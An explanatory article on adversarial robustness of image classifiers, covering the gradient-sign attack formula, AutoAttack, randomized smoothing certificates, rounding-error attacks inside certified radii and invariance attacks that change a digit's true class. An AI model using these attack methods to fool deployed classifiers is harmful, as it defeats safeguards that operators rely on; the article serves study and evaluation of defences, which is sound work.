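# Adversarial robustness, accuracy and general quality in AI systems: what a security certificate does and does not cover

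## Accuracy, robustness and certificates: what each one measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it separately from accuracy, which is how often the system is right on ordinary inputs. For some systems they can also prove mathematically that no alteration below a given size will change the answer, and they call such a proof a certificate. Testing and inspection bodies use the same word for the documents they issue about products. A system sold as certified secure against attack might still be wrong much of the time, or useless for the buyer's purpose. Whether the certificate rules out either problem depends on what was measured or proved.

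### Adversarial examples

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a different network trained on different pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong.

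The usual illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their picture, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, shows an animal that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a panda before the alteration and a gibbon after it. No number in the image moved by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The recipe fits on one line:

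x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and J the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. The attacker moves every number in the direction that increases the error, each by the same small amount ε.

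Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small steps can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who moves every number by ε in the most damaging direction shifts the total by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so steps of 0.007 can shift the total by more than 1,000 times the average weight, although no pixel looks any different. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated than a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

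### What the attacker may do

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, such as rewrite the model's parameters or replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. Every robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states what is assumed about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which include what they can change and the resources they can use. Goals vary with the application. The operator of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole system, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace, as cryptographers do with keys. They add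 that without a threat model, no experiment could refute a claim of robustness.

For images, researchers usually express the attacker's capability as a perturbation radius, the largest change to an input that a test or proof allows. Two ways of measuring that change are common. The l∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, an l∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 radius lets the attacker make large changes to a few numbers or small changes to many.

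Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested some CIFAR-10 models at an l∞ radius of 8/255 and others at an l2 radius of 0.5. A proof at one of these radii does not cover every change allowed at the other. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius. Changing a single number by 0.5, half its range, stays within the l2 radius but is roughly sixteen times the l∞ radius.

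Both distances only roughly approximate what real attackers do. Rotating a photograph slightly leaves its subject obvious but changes many pixels, so the rotated image usually falls outside a small radius. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are highly limited, but defend them as a minimum test, arguing that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Passing that test does not show that a model will withstand realistic attacks.

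### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every alteration within a given radius, so a single successful alteration makes an input count as wrong. Certified accuracy is the share that the model gets right and for which a proof shows that no alteration within the radius can change its answer.

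Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered test images correctly. Testers then attack those 90 images and find alterations that make the model misclassify 30, which leaves 60. For 45 of those 60, a separate mathematical check proves that no allowed alteration would change the model's answer.

| Images | What the testers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | The model is wrong without any attack |
| 30 | The model is right at first, and an attack makes it wrong |
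| 15 | The model stays right under every attack tried, but nobody has a proof |
| 45 | The model is right, and a proof rules out any change of answer |

Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under the attacks tried is 60%, and certified accuracy is 45%. The model's true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, because 15 images remain undecided. The attacks may have missed a damaging alteration to some of them, and others may be stable even though the proof method cannot verify it.

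For the same model, test images, distance and radius, the definitions imply that certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy. If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the model gets it right under every allowed alteration, so it also counts towards robust accuracy. Those alterations include a change of size zero, so every image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy. The result of an attack test lies between true robust accuracy and clean accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains that nobody can try every point within the radius, so testers count an image as robust when their attacks fail on it. A stronger attack invented later can lower the test result but never raise it.

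In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that attacks overestimate robust accuracy and proofs underestimate it. The two estimates can be close. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an l∞ radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein give a clean accuracy of 98.38%, an accuracy of 93.96% under their attacks and a proven lower bound of 93.32%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. The classifier's designers had reported 96.38% from their own attacks. High clean accuracy does not guarantee robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli describe a standard model, trained without any defence, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%.

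For large models, some images tend to remain neither proven stable nor shown to be vulnerable. In principle, a method can always either prove stability or produce a damaging alteration, but the problem is NP-complete, so computing time can rise very steeply as networks grow. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites results from 2021 in which leading methods needed up to five minutes per image to settle at most 80% of the images for one small network. Faster methods replace the exact calculation with a conservative approximation, so an image they return as "not verified" may still be safe.

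Papers use different terms for these measures. Mangal and colleagues call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy", and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls it "certified test set accuracy". Many papers also report the result of an attack test simply as "robust accuracy", which is more misleading. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces that usage to Madry and colleagues, who popularised the term for accuracy under one attack with a fixed step size.

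### AutoAttack

The figure depends on the attack, and the designers of a defence can accidentally run an attack badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid this problem. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like the one in the panda example and pulls the image back inside the radius if it leaves. Both versions adjust their step size automatically, but they use different measures of error. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

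Testing with several kinds of attack matters because a model can withstand one attack without being robust. When a classifier is extremely confident, rounding can turn its gradient into zeros, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under one version of projected gradient descent and 0% under the other. The paper that proposed the model had reported 31.4%. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

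AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues had already urged testers to also design attacks for each specific defence, since a ready-made attack may do badly against a new one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They also object to testing at a single radius, because one model can be more robust than another to small changes but less robust to larger ones. When they varied the l2 radius for CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

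### Two kinds of certificate

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated radius of a given input. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, define a radius R as certifying a classifier f at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance R of x. This condition does not involve the correct label, so a wrong answer can be certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an imaginary classifier that returns the same class for every input, so that all its answers qualify for a certificate even though most are wrong.

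It therefore matters which figure the seller quotes. A certified accuracy of 45% means that clean accuracy on the same test images is at least 45%, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A statement that all of a model's answers carry robustness certificates implies no minimum accuracy. Testers know the right labels, so they can count the certified answers that are also correct. In operation, as Mangal and colleagues describe, a system may compute a certificate for each new input and refuse to answer, or call in a person, when the check fails, but nobody has the right label for that input. Cullen and colleagues add that the input may already be an adversarial example, in which case the certificate can attach to the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

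The proof also rests on assumptions. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. Most kinds of proof also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jin and colleagues exploited the rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. Their attack succeeded up to 15% of the time on a neural network for handwritten digits when they also used ordinary floating-point software to measure the size of the change. They proposed fixing the problem with a form of arithmetic that tracks rounding, so the fault lay in how programmers had implemented the proofs.

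A conformity certificate is a document in which an assessor who has examined a product or organisation states that it meets named requirements. These may or may not include resistance to adversarial examples. An assessor could issue a certificate even if nobody has proved anything about the product's model, and a researcher can prove a model stable without any assessor having examined the product that uses it.

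The formulas for the three kinds of accuracy contain a model, some labelled inputs and, apart from clean accuracy, a distance and a radius. Other qualities that a buyer may care about need measurements of their own, and a conformity certificate covers them only where the named requirements do:

- Usefulness is whether the system completes the legitimate tasks that people give it, without declining harmless requests.
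- Reliability on new data is whether accuracy holds up on inputs unlike the test set, such as photographs from a different camera, when nobody is attacking.
- Fairness is whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others.
- Privacy is whether an outsider can use the model to learn about the people whose data went into its training.
- Cost is the computing time, money and human work that the system and its protection require.

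## A smoothed image classifier and what its certificate proves

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose answers can carry a robustness certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proved the largest radius that the method can certify with Gaussian noise. At the time, no other certification method had worked on full-size pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The proof assumes only that the network takes in a picture and returns a label, so a reader can follow it without knowing how the network works.

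### From noisy votes to a radius

The method starts with a trained network, the base classifier f, and defines a new one, the smoothed classifier g. Imagine adding random noise to a picture x over and over and asking f to label each noisy copy. The answer of g is the label that f would return most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The second half of the line means that every number in the picture changes by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 makes a picture very hard to recognise. Engineers therefore train f on noisy pictures, because clean ones look nothing like the copies it has to label.

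Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling:

1. Make 100 noisy copies, run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate answer.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of the candidate label, using a formula that overshoots the truth at most 0.1% of the time.
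4. If p is above 1/2, return the label with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, converts a share of the area under the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The formula in step 4 is the two-class form, which treats all other labels as one label with a probability of at most 1 − p. With a separate upper bound q on the probability of the most likely other label, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger when the other votes are spread across several labels.

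Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The smoothed classifier will answer "cat" for every picture less than 0.64 from this one in l2 distance. A bound of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16, and a bound of 0.6 would give only 0.13.

The formula follows from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a round cloud centred on the picture. At least 90% of the cloud lies where f answers "cat". The vote count does not show where the other 10% lies, so the proof assumes the arrangement that helps the attacker most. In that arrangement, a flat boundary cuts the cloud at right angles to the attacker's direction of movement, and f answers "dog" everywhere beyond it. A boundary that cuts off a tenth of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.64 here. If the attacker moves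 the picture by less than that, the centre stays on the "cat" side, so more than half of the cloud does too, and "cat" still wins. A base classifier with exactly this boundary would produce the same vote count, and "cat" would lose just beyond 0.64, so no proof based on the count alone can guarantee a larger distance.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. It does not cover a product that runs the base classifier f once on each picture, without the noise and the vote.

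The number of sampled copies also limits the radius. If all 100 copies agreed, the lower bound would be only 0.933, and with σ at 0.5 the radius could not exceed 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit is about 1.9. Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, so the researchers certified 500 ImageNet images. The 0.1% error probability applies to each run of the procedure, so among 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be false on average.

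A system that only has to predict the label can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving a picture towards a near-tie while staying within the certified radius.

The choice of σ trades accuracy for radius, as the results that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives for ImageNet show:

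| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise permits larger radii but destroys detail that the network needs to tell the classes apart.

Two other families of methods avoid sampling. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the picture with the range of values that the attacker could give it, then calculates, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed alteration can change the answer. Lipschitz methods limit how fast the scores can change as the picture changes. If the top score leads the runner-up by Δ, and the lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, the answer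 cannot change within a radius of Δ/K. Both approaches give certainty, whereas smoothing gives high probability, but their bounds become loose in deep networks, so designers usually have to train the network specifically for certification and restrict its architecture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 56.08% for one smoothed network on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14. The best figure it lists for a method without smoothing is 41.2%, on a different network.

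### The nearest change of answer

Cullen and colleagues argue that the proof bounds the distance to the nearest picture that the model classifies differently. They object to describing the certified radius as the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example, as papers often do. The two distances are the same only if the model's current answer is correct. The smoothing procedure doesn't check this, because none of its four steps uses the correct label.

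A certified picture could therefore be untouched and correctly labelled, with an adversarial example somewhere outside the radius. It could also be an adversarial example already, and the nearest picture with a different answer could be another adversarial example or a harmless picture that the model labels correctly. You cannot tell from the radius alone which case applies. Cullen and colleagues add that altered pictures may tend to get smaller radii because they lie close to a boundary between classes, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

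The constant classifier is an extreme case, because it returns the same class, say "cat", with a probability of 0.75 for every picture. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.674, or about 0.34. Every picture gets this certificate, whether it shows a cat or a lorry. On a test set of 10,000 pictures with ten classes of equal size, the classifier gets 10,000 certificates but only 1,000 correct answers, an accuracy of 10%. All the certificates are true, because the answer never changes.

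At a radius of 0.3, the classifier's certified accuracy is also only 10%, which makes the problem visible. Certified accuracy is a better measure than the number of certificates, but it has the same weaknesses as ordinary accuracy. If 95 of 100 medical scans show no disease, a classifier that always returns "no disease" reaches a certified accuracy of 95% and misses all five cases of disease. Calculating certified accuracy also requires the correct labels, so an operator classifying new, unlabeled pictures sees only an answer and a radius.

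Real classifiers also certify many wrong answers. Zargarbashi and colleagues report the share of ImageNet pictures that received a smoothing certificate next to the certified accuracy, for an older network design, ResNet-50, and for a vision transformer that first removes some of the noise. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of certified answers that were correct, and the remainder were wrong:

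| Network and l2 radius | Pictures with a certificate | Certified and correct | Wrong among the certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 10% |
| Vision transformer, 0.50 | 68.44% | 51.60% | 25% |
| Vision transformer, 0.75 | 59.77% | 48.19% | 19% |

For both networks, answers that stayed stable over a larger radius were more often right. A certificate can therefore give some statistical evidence about whether an answer on an ordinary picture is correct, but the proof does not establish this pattern, and an attacker's inputs may not follow it. The transformer's results also show that stability can grow faster than accuracy. At a radius of 0.50, it certified almost 14 more pictures per hundred than ResNet-50, but additional correct answers accounted for only four of those 14.

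Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, name two ways to report such results. Absolute certified accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of all test inputs that are both certified and classified correctly. Conditional certified accuracy is the share of certified inputs that are classified correctly. For ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14, 70.06% of inputs have a certificate and the conditional accuracy is 80%, so the absolute accuracy is 80% of 70.06%, or about 56%.

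The two accuracies can differ widely. Zhang and Frank tested methods that estimate the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, counting an estimate as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the truth. At a radius of 0.25, their own method had a conditional certified accuracy of 100% and an absolute one of 5%, because only five of the 100 test digits had a certificate that large and the estimates for all five were correct. A seller who quoted only the conditional figure could advertise perfect certified accuracy for a system that certified only 5% of its estimates at that radius. An older method, α-smoothing, had a conditional accuracy of 100% and an absolute accuracy of 39% at a radius of 0.15, but those figures come from different noise levels and so don't describe a single model.

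When a model outputs a number, a correct and certified answer can still become wrong under attack. Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on the model's own estimate and guarantee that an attacker cannot move that estimate by more than a set tolerance, 10 degrees in this case. An estimate 10 degrees from the truth counts as correct, but an attacker might push it to 20 degrees from the truth without breaking the guarantee. This cannot happen when a model chooses from a fixed list of classes, because the certificate then guarantees that the answer does not change.

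### What the certificate still gives an operator

The objection about altered pictures has an important limit, which Mangal and colleagues proved in 2023. Suppose an attacker changes a picture by at most r, and the system then computes a certificate of radius r for the altered picture. The certificate covers every picture within r of the altered one, including the original, so the model gives both the same answer. The attack therefore has not changed the model's answer, though that answer may be wrong.

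If an attacker stays within the certified radius, a wrong certified answer must be a mistake that the model would have made anyway. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the operator knows the attacker's limit, but their objection has force when the operator does not know it. Suppose the attacker moves a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat by an l2 distance of 1.5, to a point well inside the region where the model answers "dog". The new picture might well have a certified radius of 0.64, which is too small to include the original. A change of 1.5, spread evenly over the picture, moves each pixel value by less than 3% of its range, which a person might not notice.

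Mangal and colleagues distinguish this use of certificates, on each new input in operation, from their use in testing. Certified accuracy on a test set gives a lower bound on the model's expected accuracy under any attack that alters inputs from the same source within the radius. This bound is an estimate from a limited sample, and the theorem assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the radius.

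A system that refuses to answer whenever the check fails is safe only if somebody can deal with the refused inputs. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can make checks fail, which leaves the system less useful even though it never gives a manipulated answer. They also consider smoothing too slow for checking every input. This is one reason they favour Lipschitz methods, for which engineers can calculate the limit K once, before the system goes into use.

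### A radius depends on its distance

An l2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one number in a CIFAR-10 picture by half its range, or all 3,072 numbers by a much smaller amount. If every number moves by r, the l2 distance is r × √3072, or about 55.4r, so r can be at most 0.5/55.4, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. The certificate therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only about 2.3/255, less than a third of the 8/255 that many attack tests use.

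Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, for a picture with d numbers, an l2 certificate of radius R guarantees an l∞ radius of R/√d. In the opposite direction, the radius stays the same. An l∞ certificate of 8/255, or about 0.03, guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, because an attacker limited by l2 distance can put the whole change into one pixel.

The loss grows with the size of the picture. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ radius of about 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Brightening every pixel by one step is invisible, but it produces an l2 distance of 1.52, which is outside the certificate. The smoothed classifier may well withstand the change, but the proof does not guarantee it. A better analysis of the same vote count could not extend the guarantee, because the l2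 ball is exactly the region that can be certified from that count.

### Proofs that computers round and proofs on average

Rounding can invalidate a proof. Jin and colleagues looked for violations by moving a picture almost exactly as far as the computed radius, in the direction that reaches the boundary between two classes soonest. They then tried many nearby values that the computer can represent, in case rounding had made the radius slightly too large. For a linear classifier, the radius has a simple exact formula, so according to the proof no such search can succeed. The search succeeded more than half of the time on randomly generated linear classifiers and up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

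Those rates come from tests that also measured the attacker's change with ordinary rounding. When Jin and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the true size of the change, the success rates fell but stayed above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not fix the proof, because the error depends on the data and on how many calculations the model performs. They still found violations in some cases after subtracting 0.1. Their tests covered linear classifiers and a network verified by bound propagation, so the rates do not apply to smoothing.

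Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. Their version of smoothing runs the network 2,000 times for each picture. They replace most of these runs with a quick test that adds noise once and approves the answer if the network's score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing procedure on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures and choose a value at which the quick test rarely approves an answer that the full procedure would not certify. Each new picture then needs 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one to approve it.

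They give up the guarantee for each individual picture. The method's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits an average. Over many future inputs, at most 5% should be ones where an attack has changed the answer and the quick test still approves it. The error rate can exceed 5% in rare classes, and the guarantee lapses if the pictures in use stop resembling those used to set the threshold. The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the test rejects, so the error rate among approved pictures may be higher.

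The quicker test also approves fewer answers. For ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56.11% of the pictures, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing, and certified accuracy fell from 56.08% to 48.53%. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. At a radius of 0.50, the quick test approved 29.01% of the pictures, compared with 54.65% for full smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest it for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. It would be a poor choice for safety checks on single decisions, and a buyer could not tell from the word "certified" alone which guarantee applies.

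### Security theatre or a minimum requirement

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company that hears the word "guarantee" and believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other defences, even though attackers can still rotate a picture, make larger changes or use another distance measure. Publishing certificates can even help attackers, who can skip searching within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

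They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit if sellers present certificates as definitive proof. They support this prediction about behaviour with argument and a comparison with privacy guarantees, but cite no cases in which a certificate led a company to drop other defences.

Mangal and colleagues defend certification, though they concede that companies have not widely adopted certified defences and that the usual threat model is unrealistic in two ways. It excludes some changes that real attackers can make, and it assumes that attackers fully control every number in the input, which many do not. They argue that a model should at least resist small changes before it is used where security matters. If an invisible change can reverse a model's answer, the model is relying on something that no person would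 accept as a reason. They also argue that nobody can formally define every change that leaves a picture's meaning intact, whereas a limit on distance can be defined and used in a proof. The same approach extends to some other changes. For example, researchers have certified models against rotation by limiting the angle instead of the change to the pixels.

They also argue that a correct certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided those attacks stay within the radius. Testing cannot give that assurance, and the charge of security theatre does not weaken it. Designers of defences have repeatedly claimed robustness on the basis of attack tests, only for someone to invent a stronger attack.

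The minimum-requirement argument gives a buyer good reason to reject a model that fails at small radii, but much less reason to trust one that passes, particularly when the certificate for a full-size photograph does not cover a one-step change to every pixel. The two papers contradict each other less on the mathematics than their titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues' theorem protects an operator whose attackers stay within the radius, and Cullen and colleagues ask sellers to state that condition instead of promising general security. An operator who does not know how far an attacker can alter an input cannot know whether the condition holds.

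## A digit classifier certified to keep giving the wrong answer

Keeping the same answer throughout a radius is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same there too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits, within the radius that a proof covered, until people read a different digit. As the proof guaranteed, the classifier mostly kept its original answer, which was now wrong.

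### The altered digits

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier came from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained networks specifically so that interval bound propagation could verify them. At an l∞ radius of 0.4, their best network had 97.83% clean accuracy and 87.94% certified accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues ran a pretrained network from this work and give its certified accuracy as at least 87%.

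A radius of 0.4 is large. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. An attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 anywhere on the black background. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could tell them apart.

The researchers made most of their altered digits with a program. To alter a 1, for example, the program took training pictures of a 4 or a 7, tried slightly rotating, shifting and resizing them, and picked the version closest to the original. It then moved each pixel of the original towards that version, by no more than the radius. The program didn't use a classifier, so the same pictures could test any model. It produced 100 pictures at each radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the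 limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. All labellers gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% did for the other two.

| l∞ radius | Made by | Pictures that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
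| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

On the 100 pictures that the program made at radius 0.4, the certified classifier returned the original label 96 times. It agreed with the human labellers on 63% of the 100, according to the paper's detailed results, or 60%, according to its introduction. On the handmade pictures it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among ten digits. A classifier that always returned the original label would also score 12%, because people had changed their answer on 88% of those pictures.

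The proof was correct, and the few changed answers don't contradict it, because about one test digit in eight had no certificate. But when researchers calculate certified accuracy, they count an altered digit as correct if the classifier returns the original label, and at this radius that label no longer fits some of the pictures. Mangal and colleagues' lower bound on accuracy under attack holds only if the true label doesn't change within the radius. Here it did, so the 87% was not a lower bound on how often the classifier would agree with people. The handmade digits started from randomly chosen test pictures, which suggests a true figure nearer 12%, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

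### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

A classifier makes a sensitivity error when its answer changes and should not, and an invariance error when its answer should change and does not. Almost all the attacks described so far look for sensitivity errors. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already defined the other kind for alterations of any size, and Tramèr and colleagues restricted it to alterations within a radius. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and O(x) for the label that people give. Starting from a picture x that the classifier gets right, an altered picture x′ within distance ε is

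- a sensitivity error if f(x′) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x′) = O(x);
- an invariance error if f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x), and people still recognise x′ as one of the classes.

The last condition excludes ruined pictures. A certificate at radius ε rules out the first kind of error but not the second, the invariance error. In fact, if x has a certificate and some picture within the radius belongs to another class, an invariance error is certain.

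The constant classifier from the previous section never makes a sensitivity error, but any change of true class produces an invariance error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, gives a more realistic example, in which a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. On MNIST this is a strong defence, because a change of less than 0.5 rarely pushes a pixel across the threshold. But rounding also deletes any new stroke that an attacker draws at an intensity of 0.4. If the stroke turns a 1 into a 4, a person sees the 4, while the network receives the same rounded image of a 1 as before.

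Tramèr and colleagues compared several defended classifiers with an undefended one. The table gives their results at an l∞ radius of 0.3. The middle column shows accuracy under ordinary attacks, which look for sensitivity errors. The last column shows agreement with people on the pictures that people had relabelled. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of one defence. In adversarial training, engineers attack the network during training and teach it to keep returning the original label.

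| Classifier | Accuracy under ordinary attacks | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% |

The last column rests on few pictures, because people relabelled only about a fifth of the 100. The order is still striking, and a further experiment supports it. When the researchers trained networks against increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, so the harm extended beyond its training radius.

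### Why the radius cannot be right for every picture

The general argument starts from the claim that the usual distances between pictures do not follow meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every picture, all other pictures of the same class are closer to it than any picture of a different class. The l2 distance is not aligned. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an l2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible.

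For a picture x, ε* is the distance to the nearest picture that people would put in another class. If the distance measure is misaligned at x, some picture further away than ε* still belongs to the same class as x. If engineers make the classifier stable only up to ε*, it may misclassify that picture, which is a sensitivity error. If they make it stable beyond ε*, it must misclassify the nearest picture from the other class, which is an invariance error. The value of ε* also differs from picture to picture (a 1 needs less ink to become a 7 than to become an 8), so a single radius for a whole test set can be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

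Finding a better distance is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had such a distance could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example belongs to the right class, so this method would never make a mistake. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect classifier could define the distance between two pictures as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

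A certificate requires only that no picture inside its radius belongs to a different class from the original, and an ordinary distance can meet that condition if the radius is small enough. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a distance that is right about every pair of pictures.

### Why ordinary test data hide the problem

A classifier can give the same answer when a digit's true class changes and still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to tidy data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of them might never include one of the altered pictures. Tidy data also contain shortcuts. The number of pixels brighter than one half predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't affect this clue much, even though the amount of ink isn't what makes a digit an 8.

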